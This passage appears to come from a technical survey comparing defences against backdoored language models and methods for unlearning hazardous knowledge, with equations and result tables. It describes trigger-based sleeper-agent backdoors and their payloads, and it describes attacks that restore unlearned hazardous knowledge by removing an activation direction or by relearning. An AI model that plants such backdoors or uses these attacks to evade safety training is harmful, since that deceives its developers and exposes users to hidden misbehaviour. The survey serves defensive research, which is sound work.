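The abstract's figure of less than 1% covers only the two reinforcement-learning backdoors, with GPT-4 as the judge. Scores for ordinary conversation rose in all eight models, but planting the backdoors had badly damaged some of them. One scored 3.62 out of 10 before the repair and 4.23 after, while the base model can reach 6.37.

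The code result also required more knowledge than the others. For the first seven models, the defender supplied only refusals and the word "Sure". For the code model, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 examples from the attacker's own dataset of unsafe code, which they had held back from training. The test also had only 17 tasks, so a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all of them about one time in twenty. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to work less well when the defender guesses the wrong kind of behaviour, for instance by training against jailbreaks when the backdoor inserts particular web addresses.

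Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a search for one universal token string, followed by the same kind of weight update. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end of the prompt and the search used 12 tokens in the same position, attack success fell to 6.6%, close to BEEAR's 5.0%. When the real trigger was at the start, attack success was 79.2% after the string search and 8.3% after BEEAR. The string search took more than 20 hours on eight GPUs, while BEEAR took about six minutes. The training string had to match the trigger's position, but BEEAR's perturbation at layer 9 did not, presumably because attention had by then carried the trigger's effect to the last tokens. Layers 9 to 12 worked best, but the researchers measured this with the real triggers, which a defender would not have.

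### Preference training with latent attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If $P_0$ is the model before training and $\sigma$ the logistic function, the DPO loss for a better answer $y$ and a worse one $\tilde y$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{P_0(\tilde y\mid x)}\right),$$

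where $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss favours a change in the preference. The attack minimises this loss with $y$ and $\tilde y$ exchanged, using a separate perturbation for each example at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The weight updates follow the usual LAT procedure, with ordinary DPO on helpful conversations in between.

They applied this to the five models with secret keywords, whose backdoors came from reinforcement learning, and used a reward model to score how safe the answers were. The table covers four of the triggers.

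| Trigger | Before | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | With LAT and approximate triggers | After DPO with LAT, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| `SpyL4bb` | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 | 4.01 |

For SpyL4bb, the reward with the trigger present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO and to 2.78 with DPO and LAT. DPO alone hardly helped with the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor and strengthened a fifth, CalatheaOrnata. DPO used the same data without perturbations, so it provides the comparison needed to interpret the pirate result, and it shows that the latent attacks were mainly responsible for removing the backdoors.

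The last column shows that removal was incomplete. If the trigger no longer had any effect, the rewards with and without it would be about equal. The gap after LAT was 1.1 points for SpyL4bb and almost 4 points for ILoveAppleJuice.

Sheshadri and colleagues described the bad behaviour using only a public dataset of harmful and harmless answers, with no outputs from the triggered models. A defender looking for vulnerable code or a secret political slant would need examples of that behaviour instead.

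In a second set of runs, the training prompts also included approximate triggers from a competition in which teams tried to reconstruct the real ones. With LAT, the approximate triggers raised the reward by 0.5 to 1.1 points for the four triggers in the table, and reduced the gap for SpyL4bb from 1.1 points to 0.3. With DPO alone, they helped on two triggers and made almost no difference on the rest. But the teams were told how long the real triggers were and where they were placed, which a defender would not normally know.

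Newer tools make it easier to detect backdoors and search for their triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for memorised training examples and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the response. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they might still be useful as approximate triggers. If a phrase moves the activations part of the way towards those the real trigger produces, the latent attack needs a smaller perturbation.

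On CalatheaOrnata, BEEAR's shared perturbation brought the reward score with the trigger to 2.71, and DPO with LAT and approximate triggers brought it to 2.43. The difference is small, and the two studies used different training data and test prompts.

Neither study trained a model on random noise, so they don't show that the defender has to optimise the perturbation. Casper and colleagues did include noise in their backdoor experiments and found that it could entrench a backdoor, as could embedding attacks and latent attacks.

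### How many dimensions a trigger uses

BEEAR's shared vector can imitate a trigger only if the trigger shifts different prompts in much the same way. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested this assumption on image classifiers. They made 100 pairs of images with and without a known trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at layer $\ell$:

$$\hat b_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(h_\ell(x_i^{\text{trigger}})-h_\ell(x_i)\big).$$

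They then subtracted $\hat b_\ell$ from the activations of other triggered images while the model ran, without changing its weights. In 10 of 21 settings, this restored accuracy to within one percentage point of its level on clean images. The largest gap was 13.4 points.

The best layer for subtraction depended on the attack. When the trigger was a small patch on CIFAR-10 images, subtraction worked at the first of five layers, with 91.1% accuracy. For a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, accuracy was 13.3% at the first layer and 89.7% at the third. For an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, subtraction worked only at the last layer. Accuracy was 88.1% there and 22.4% one layer earlier. A trigger can therefore cause varied shifts in one layer and a nearly constant shift in a later one, so a defender who trains against one vector at the wrong layer may miss the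 backdoor.

Finding the direction is harder without the trigger. When Ahlers and colleagues estimated it from a stream of images that another detector had flagged, accuracy at the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89%. Backdoors with several goals may need several directions, and they leave that case to future work.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted such backdoors in language models through LoRA adapters, small weight updates that people share online. Each adapter adds $BA$ to a weight matrix, where $B$ has eight columns. If a trigger changes the input to that matrix by $\Delta z$, the adapter's output changes by $BA\,\Delta z$, which lies in the span of $B$'s columns, a space of at most eight dimensions. For each matrix, they collected these output shifts, found their leading direction $u$, and replaced $B$ with $(I-uu^\top)B$.

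On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, this reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero. Removing a random direction instead gave a rate of 72.9%. Using one common direction for all matrices with the same output size reduced the success rate only to 24.2%, because the leading directions differed from matrix to matrix.

Fu and Gao then trained an adapter with two unrelated payloads. One trigger produced a malicious shell command and the other a phishing message in Chinese. Even though the payloads were unrelated, the leading direction still accounted for 81% of the squared size of the shifts, and the second for only 10%. Removing the leading direction stopped both payloads. They suggest that it switches the model away from its normal reply, whichever payload follows.

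The form of the trigger was a bigger obstacle to removal than the number of payloads. When the trigger was a sentence structure, a rhetorical double negative, removing one direction still left a 54% attack success rate. On another model, Spark-X2.6-4B, the trained trigger still worked every time. The backdoor there was spread across all eight of the adapter's channels, and Fu and Gao had to shrink all of $B$ to 30% of its size to stop it.

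One further result makes it doubtful that the direction belongs to the trigger at all. Fu and Gao repeated the procedure with polite suffixes such as "thank you" in place of any trigger, and attack success again fell to zero. Let $a=A\,\Delta z$, let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the two largest singular values of $B$, and let $a_1$ and $a_\perp$ be the parts of $a$ along and perpendicular to the input direction that $B$ amplifies most. They prove that the angle $\theta$ between the shift and $B$'s leading output direction satisfies

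$$\tan\theta\le\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\cdot\frac{\|a_\perp\|}{|a_1|}.$$

Multiplying by $B$ thus makes the shifts from different suffixes point in more similar directions. The method removes the adapter's strongest effects, which in a poisoned adapter often include the backdoor. In a harmless adapter trained to make a model give short replies, it removed much of that effect, and the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters.

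The evidence from adapters is therefore a poor guide to backdoors from full fine-tuning or pretraining, where no such limit on rank applies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* provides some evidence on those backdoors. It reports that linear probes, which score an activation by its component along one direction, almost perfectly detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger. However, the backdoor may not act through the direction that a probe uses to detect it.

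### Removing one backdoor by removing another

If triggers share part of their mechanism, a defender could weaken unknown triggers by training on a known one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), using ordinary text training without latent perturbations. Their six models each had eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Duende Lagom Boketto". The triggers switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

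The method for removing a backdoor was to insert its trigger into ordinary text and train the model to continue as if the trigger were not there. Only 1% of the training samples contained the trigger, and training took 20 steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left all eight backdoors in place, so forgetting alone does not explain why removing one backdoor suppressed another.

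The two fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception, because removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them in any of the models, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. Removing a backdoor also weakened backdoors learned at an earlier training stage. The Gaperon models had acquired their French and German backdoors in pretraining, and removing a lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later made both less effective.

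To explain which removals transfer, they measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on triggered text. They compared this profile with the one from removing the target backdoor directly. The closer the two profiles, the less often the target backdoor still worked, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models. The profile records only the size of each component's change, so two removals could have the same profile but move the activations in different directions. The correlation therefore does not show that the backdoors share a latent direction. The distance between profiles and the backdoor's success rate also both tend to fall during training, which raises the correlation. Fu and Gao provide more direct evidence. In an adapter with three triggers, they found cosines of 0.44 to 0.55 between the shifts, a substantial but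 partial overlap.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. This would replace the artificial perturbation in BEEAR or LAT with the shift that a real trigger causes. The main doubt is whether the method also removes backdoors whose triggers differ in kind from the planted ones. All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. Fu and Gao had trouble with the double negative, which suggests that a grammatical trigger could be much harder to remove this way.

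### Suppressed or erased

A backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger may still be present in the weights. To test for this, Fu and Gao fine-tuned repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked 100% of the time in the model from which they had removed one direction per matrix, but never in a clean model given the same examples. The repaired model's loss on those examples was 0.40 in the first pass, compared with 2.27 for the clean model, so much of the backdoor had evidently survived the repair. After two passes the clean model also reached 100%, so only the first pass can show whether a backdoor was suppressed or erased.

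The difference depended on how much of the trigger's effect remained. Removing further directions from both $A$ and $B$ reduced the remaining shift from 58% of its original size to 12%, and success after the first pass fell from 100% to zero. By then, the removals had also eliminated two-thirds of $B$. After two passes, success was back at 100%, as in the clean model. Subtraction alone can't be expected to do better, since a model that never had the backdoor learns it just as quickly.

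Fu and Gao included a random-noise control, but it perturbed the weights, not the activations. They added Gaussian noise to the poisoned adapter until its weight update was more than twice its original size, and the backdoor still came back fully in one pass. When they instead rotated the poisoned update at random, which kept its size but changed its directions, the model relearned the backdoor no faster than a clean one. This agrees with the earlier calculation for activations, in which isotropic noise has very little effect on any particular direction.

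BEEAR and LAT change the weights by training, which could leave less of the backdoor behind than a projection does. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour. Neither they nor Zeng and colleagues retrained their repaired models on poisoned examples to see whether the backdoor would return. Suppressing the backdoor may be enough for someone who runs a repaired model without further changes. It protects a model less well if others will fine-tune it, because a few poisoned examples in their data could bring the backdoor back.

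## Unlearning under latent perturbations

Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model's weights, much as repair can leave a backdoor there after the model stops responding to the trigger. Developers have added both random noise and optimised attacks to unlearning, though often to defend against different threats.

### Three ways an unlearned model can fail

An attacker can extract forgotten knowledge with a prompt, which shifts the activations, or by relearning, which changes the weights. Even without an attacker, an unlearned model can answer a harmless question badly if the question contains a word from the forget set, because unlearning has damaged the model's response to that word.

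Most of the experiments use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its biology forget set consists of research papers, so the questions test whether forgetting carries over to a different format. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten everything should score about 25%. Zephyr-7B, the usual test model, starts at about 64% on biology and 44% on cybersecurity.

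### Sending activations to a random vector

Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024 together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and trains the model to minimise

$$\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\|^2 .$$

$x_f$ is text from the forget set and $x_r$ is text from the retain set. $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the trained and original models at one layer. The first term pushes the activation of every forget-set token toward the same point, $cu$, and the second keeps retain-set activations close to their original values. For Zephyr-7B, the usual settings are layer 7, $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$, and only layers 5 to 7 are trainable.

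RMU trains the model towards a random target instead of adding random noise to its activations. It draws $u$ once, and the model learns to produce the shift itself. The shift remains after training, unlike the temporary $\delta$ of noise training. The target is also not isotropic across draws. RMU draws each entry of $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so all the entries are positive and two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas two isotropic vectors in 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

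*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) explains why the model then gives wrong or nonsensical answers. If every forget-set token ends up close to $cu$, the later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the text, so they lack the information they need to answer. The same effect hinders GCG. Swapping one prompt token for another hardly changes the activation, so the gradient that guides the search is close to zero.

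A failed gradient search is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone, and other attacks on the same kind of model show that much of it remains. In their work on random perturbations, Dang and colleagues tested an RMU model that scored 28.0% on the biology questions. A strengthened version of GCG raised this only to 30.9%. They then computed the difference between the mean activations of the unlearned and original models at each layer and removed that direction, which raised accuracy to 64.0%, compared with 64.5% for the original model. Directions computed from cybersecurity text restored biology accuracy to 61.2%, probably because RMU maps both topics to similar activations. These results show that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge behind a directional shift, although an attacker who already had the original model would not need this method.

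The constant $c$ has to suit the model and the layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues found that the forget loss does not converge when the activations' norm is larger than $c$, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's norm in proportion to that of the original activation. But a larger target norm also makes the model more fragile when a forget-set word appears in a harmless question.

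### Random Noise Augmentation

To measure this fragility, Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget set. The original Zephyr-7B answered 59.8% of the altered questions correctly. The RMU model answered 47.3% correctly, down from 56.8% on the unaltered questions. Dang and colleagues describe this as an accidental backdoor, with the forget-set word as the trigger and the random target as the resulting behaviour.

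Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), changes only the part of the loss that preserves knowledge:

1. Run a retain-set text through the frozen original model.
2. Add Gaussian noise $\delta$, with variance $\nu$ in each entry, to its activations at one layer.
3. Train the new model to match the noisy activations, or the predictions that the original model computes from them.

The noise therefore goes into the training target and never into the model being trained. For RMU with noise at the layer where the loss applies, this has a surprising consequence:

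$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta-(h_0+\delta)\|^2=\|h_\theta-h_0\|^2+d\nu .$$

The extra term does not depend on the weights, so on average the noise does not change the objective. It only makes the gradients fluctuate, which may lead training to a different solution. In methods that match predictions, however, the noise passes through the later layers and changes the average target.

The best setting for RMU in Dang and colleagues' experiments was $\nu=0.03$. If $\nu$ is a variance, as their notation indicates, the noise has a typical norm of about 11, which is larger than the RMU target's norm of 6.5, although they call the noise small.

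They apply the trace formula for noise to forgetting rather than to RNA. They use it to treat moving forget-set activations to a random point as roughly equivalent to raising the forget-set loss directly. But the formula holds for small shifts that average to zero, and RMU's shift towards a fixed target doesn't fit either condition well.

A separate theorem concerns the protection RNA gives. Suppose a forget-set word shifts the activations by Gaussian noise of variance $\eta$ per entry, and let $r$ be the length of the loss gradient with the word present divided by its length without it. The probability that RNA cancels or reverses the word's effect on the loss is then approximately

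$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right).$$

With $\eta=\nu$ and $r=1$, the probability is 35%. (The variances in the proof imply $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ instead of $1+r$, which would give 30%.) More noise raises the probability, but never above 50%. The proof treats an RNA model as an ordinary unlearned model with random noise added to its activations, and enough noise makes the loss equally likely to rise or fall when the word appears. The guarantee is weak because it does not show that the word does less damage on average.

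The measured improvements are more persuasive. The table shows accuracy on Zephyr-7B without and with RNA. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a version of DPO that uses only rejected answers, here the forget-set text.

| Unlearning method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forget-set word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% → 29.8% | 56.8% → 56.9% | 47.3% → 52.3% |
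| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% → 30.0% | 56.7% → 56.4% | 43.3% → 56.6% |
| NPO, KL penalty on retain set | 27.2% → 27.7% | 55.8% → 55.5% | 29.4% → 48.0% |
| DPO, squared error on retain set | 25.9% → 29.2% | 53.5% → 53.0% | 24.9% → 56.0% |

Two standard ways to prevent overfitting, weight decay and dropout, were less reliable. RNA also helped with real questions on subjects close to the forget set. On Llama-3-8B, it raised an RMU model's accuracy in college biology from 34.7% to 60.4%.

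WMDP accuracy rose in every row, so part of the benefit may come from weaker forgetting. An experiment on news articles strengthens this concern. With $c$ set too high, RMU had destroyed most of the model's knowledge of the articles it was meant to retain. RNA raised the score on those articles from 18.0 to 51.0, but also raised the score on the articles the model was meant to forget from 13.7 to 53.9. A fairer test would compare RNA with a milder form of RMU that has the same WMDP accuracy.

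### Whether the shift is isotropic

RNA's theory assumes that a forget-set word shifts activations by isotropic Gaussian noise. If so, isotropic noise would match the threat unusually closely. To support the assumption, Dang and colleagues measured the shifts at layer 7 and projected them onto the first two principal components. The distributions were centred near zero and looked roughly Gaussian.

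The plots show only the first two components, so they do not establish isotropy, which requires equal variance in all 4,096 directions. Those components could look Gaussian even if they held nearly all the variance. The plots also leave out any other direction in which a small shift might cause most of the damage.

The backdoor interpretation also suggests that the threat is directional, since RMU trains the activations of forget-set tokens to move to one fixed target, $cu$. Removing a single direction at each layer restored nearly all the biology knowledge, as expected if the shift is in one direction. Attention carries the shift from the forget-set word to other tokens, where it may be more varied. Training on shifts of various sizes towards $cu$ would help to distinguish between the two possibilities, but the published comparisons do not include this.

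RNA gave plain RMU no benefit when the inserted text was a longer phrase, of two to 16 tokens, closely related to the forget set. At 16 tokens, accuracy was 41.8% without RNA and 41.4% with it. Other methods still improved, and the accuracy of the DPO model in the table rose from 32.6% to 52.2%. Isotropic noise can therefore be useful even if the threat is not isotropic, but the results depend heavily on the unlearning method.

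Models trained with RNA recovered hazardous knowledge faster than ordinary unlearned models when fine-tuned on forget-set examples, and they generally recovered more of it when fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues suggest that a smoother loss makes later training easier. Against attacks that extract knowledge without fine-tuning, RNA helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Optimised attacks on the forget set

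Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. They optimised the latent attack to restore the forgotten knowledge by making the model predict forget-set text accurately. Gradient ascent trains the model to give that text a low probability, and with LAT the model must do so despite the attack. With RMU, they applied the attack just before the RMU layer, and the model must still send the activations to $cu$.

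Adding LAT made unlearning more thorough, lowering biology accuracy after gradient ascent from 37.4% to 26.9% and cybersecurity accuracy after RMU from 28.4% to 24.4%. RMU with LAT scored a further 1.2 percentage points lower on MMLU than RMU alone.

In the relearning test on two forget-set examples, fine-tuning closed on average 59.9% of the gap to the original model with LAT, compared with 74.7% without it. The accuracy after relearning was as follows:

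| Unlearning method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

The LAT models ended with less hazardous knowledge in all four comparisons, but this doesn't mean that they relearned more slowly. Relearning raised RMU's cybersecurity accuracy by 6.6 percentage points both with and without LAT. For gradient ascent on biology, it added 28.5 points with LAT and 25.6 without. Much of the LAT models' advantage after relearning existed before it. However, scores near 25% don't measure how deeply a model has forgotten, so the initial scores may miss some of LAT's benefit. The results also vary between runs. For RMU on biology, the standard errors over three runs were 5.8 points without LAT and 7.4 with it, about as large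 as the difference between the two models' scores.

### Harry Potter and the whitened budget

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it on a version of the text with the names and other distinctive details replaced by generic ones, and trained it to assign a lower probability to the original text. GPT-4 then scored how much knowledge of the books appeared in the model's answers. The tests included questions in Spanish, a jailbreak asking for help on behalf of a grandmother's forgetful grandchild, and prompts that contained a summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book.

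The main experiment used the ordinary spherical budget, and a second used a whitened budget. The whitening used the spread of activations estimated from the Harry Potter text and its generic version, so that the attack would favour directions relevant to the subject. In the table, lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Experiment | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
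| Original model | 46.7% | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Main experiment, without LAT | 45.6% | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Main experiment, with LAT | 43.9% | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Second experiment, without LAT | 43.2% | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Second experiment, with whitened LAT | 44.0% | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the second approach gave weaker unlearning but a better trade-off with general ability. The trade-off improved only relative to training without LAT. Adding LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points in the main experiment and raised it by 0.8 in the second. The LAT model's score was almost the same in both experiments, at 43.9% and 44.0%.

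The whitened budget may not be responsible for either effect, because the second experiment also trained low-rank adapters of rank 64 instead of updating the weights directly. This change matters even in the rows without LAT, which involve no perturbation and so no budget. There, MMLU still fell from 45.6% to 43.2%, and the score on the opening lines tripled. Separating the causes would require one run with adapters and a spherical budget, and another with a whitened budget and no adapters.

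### Relearning as a change in weights

A latent perturbation can imitate the start of relearning better than one might expect. Suppose a layer computes $a=Wh$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the relearning loss with respect to $a$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on $W$ changes the outputs for the training text and for another prompt with input $h'$ by

$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\|h\|^2 g,\qquad \Delta a'=-\eta\,(h^\top h')\,g .$$

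On the training text, an optimised latent attack on the same loss takes its first step in this direction. On other prompts, the shift lies along the same line, and its size depends on how similar the inputs are. Isotropic noise has almost no component along $g$. But fine-tuning changes many layers over many steps, so a perturbation at a few layers reproduces less of the total change as fine-tuning continues.

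Perturbing the weights matches relearning more directly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that trains a model to have a low loss throughout a small region around its weights. With $\ell_f$ as the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ as the retain loss, they solve

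$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change in the weights. A single gradient computation gives the approximate worst case, $\delta=\rho\,\nabla\ell_f/\|\nabla\ell_f\|$, which adds a penalty of about $\rho\|\nabla\ell_f\|$. The tested alternative adds Gaussian noise to the weights and minimises the average forget loss. For a single layer with input $h$, Gaussian weight noise of variance $\sigma^2$ causes an isotropic shift in the output, with variance $\sigma^2\|h\|^2$ in each entry. Comparing worst-case and random weight changes is therefore closely parallel to comparing optimised attacks and noise in latent space.

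The table gives the share of WMDP biology questions that Zephyr-7B answered wrongly after NPO unlearning. Higher is better, and the original model got about 36% wrong.

| Training | Before relearning | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs | 60 examples, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 74% | 57% | 37% | 37% |
| With weight noise | 74% | 65% | 42% | 41% |
| With weight averaging | 74% | 69% | 43% | 40% |
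| With SAM | 74% | 70% | 59% | 45% |

After an attack of one epoch on 20 examples, random noise gave more than half of SAM's benefit, and averaging the weights over training did almost as well as SAM. After three epochs, only SAM kept most of the unlearning in place, which supports matching the perturbation to the direction of the attack. Attacks with more data were harder to resist, and with 60 examples SAM's advantage over ordinary NPO was only eight percentage points.

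The training perturbation is also much smaller than a real attack. Fan and colleagues set its radius $\rho$ to 0.01, and a radius of 0.1 interfered with unlearning. One step of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ would move seven billion weights a distance of about 0.8. The weights that relearning reaches are therefore outside SAM's training region, and SAM works by making the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

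Perturbing the weights also helped against adversarial prompts. A strengthened GCG attack recovered no knowledge when unlearning used either SAM or weight noise, whereas ordinary NPO was much less robust. Ordinary NPO barely changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, and SAM changed them more. A weight perturbation shifts activations on every prompt, which may be why it helps against both relearning and adversarial prompts. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) also uses SAM to make unlearning withstand relearning, in models that process images as well as text.

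Fan and colleagues describe Tamirisa and colleagues' version of tamper-resistant training as meta-learning, which generally means simulating some fine-tuning steps and then adjusting the starting weights according to the result. Unlike a single SAM step, this can capture the long, curved path that fine-tuning takes, but the developer must choose which fine-tuning attacks to simulate.

### Perturbing selected attention heads

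*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) returns to perturbing activations but aims to resist fine-tuning. Its method, ALMPU, first looks for the attention heads most involved in hazardous knowledge. It freezes the model, trains a multiplier for each entry of each head's output to help the model predict forget-set text, and selects the heads whose multipliers change most. It then alternates between updating the weights with the RMU loss and optimising a perturbation of the selected heads.

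The perturbation is one learned vector per head, shared across prompts. It is trained to restore the original model's predictions on forget-set text, and so to undo the unlearning, as an attacker would. According to the description, the weight updates do not involve the perturbation, but then it could not affect the weights at all, so presumably it stays in place during those updates.

The table shows the share of WMDP biology questions answered wrongly after fine-tuning on forget-set text. The original model gets 35.4% wrong.

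| Method | No fine-tuning | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.1% | 46.5% | 39.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% |
| Gradient ascent, all layers perturbed | 68.4% | 55.3% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% |
| RMU | 70.9% | 59.2% | 51.6% | 38.2% | 36.1% |
| ALMPU | 70.1% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 54.6% | 42.2% |

ALMPU delayed relearning considerably, but 50 examples still restored most of the lost knowledge. This is consistent with the idea that latent perturbations imitate the early steps of fine-tuning better than the later ones. ALMPU and SAM are hard to compare because the relearning tests differed in strength. After 20 examples, NPO's error rate was 57% in the tests by Fan and colleagues and 40% in those by Tian and Zhou.

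Selecting heads mainly improved the initial unlearning. When Tian and Zhou perturbed every head in the layer, the model got only 63.9% of questions wrong before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, it got 43.1% wrong, slightly more than with selected heads. The error rate after 50 examples was 38.2% when they perturbed a random quarter of the heads. Perturbing the relevant heads seems to matter for robustness, while not perturbing the others makes unlearning easier. ALMPU had no advantage over plain RMU against fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. After 500 examples, the error rates were 68.1% for ALMPU and 68.5% for RMU.

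### Tests by other researchers

These relearning tests are short, and defences often do worse when other researchers test them. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred. The benchmark applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models to make such results comparable.

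*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) notes that defences against fine-tuning typically remove more than the intended knowledge. Its own method does not resist fine-tuning of all the weights, but the developer can restore much of the effect by reapplying the same unlearning update afterwards. This could help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but not one that has released the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes another option, which is to keep the material out of the pretraining data.

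A defence that resists fine-tuning may still fail against an attacker who doesn't fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success against such defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning. In response, they changed the training objective so that the model also learns to resist removal of the refusal direction.
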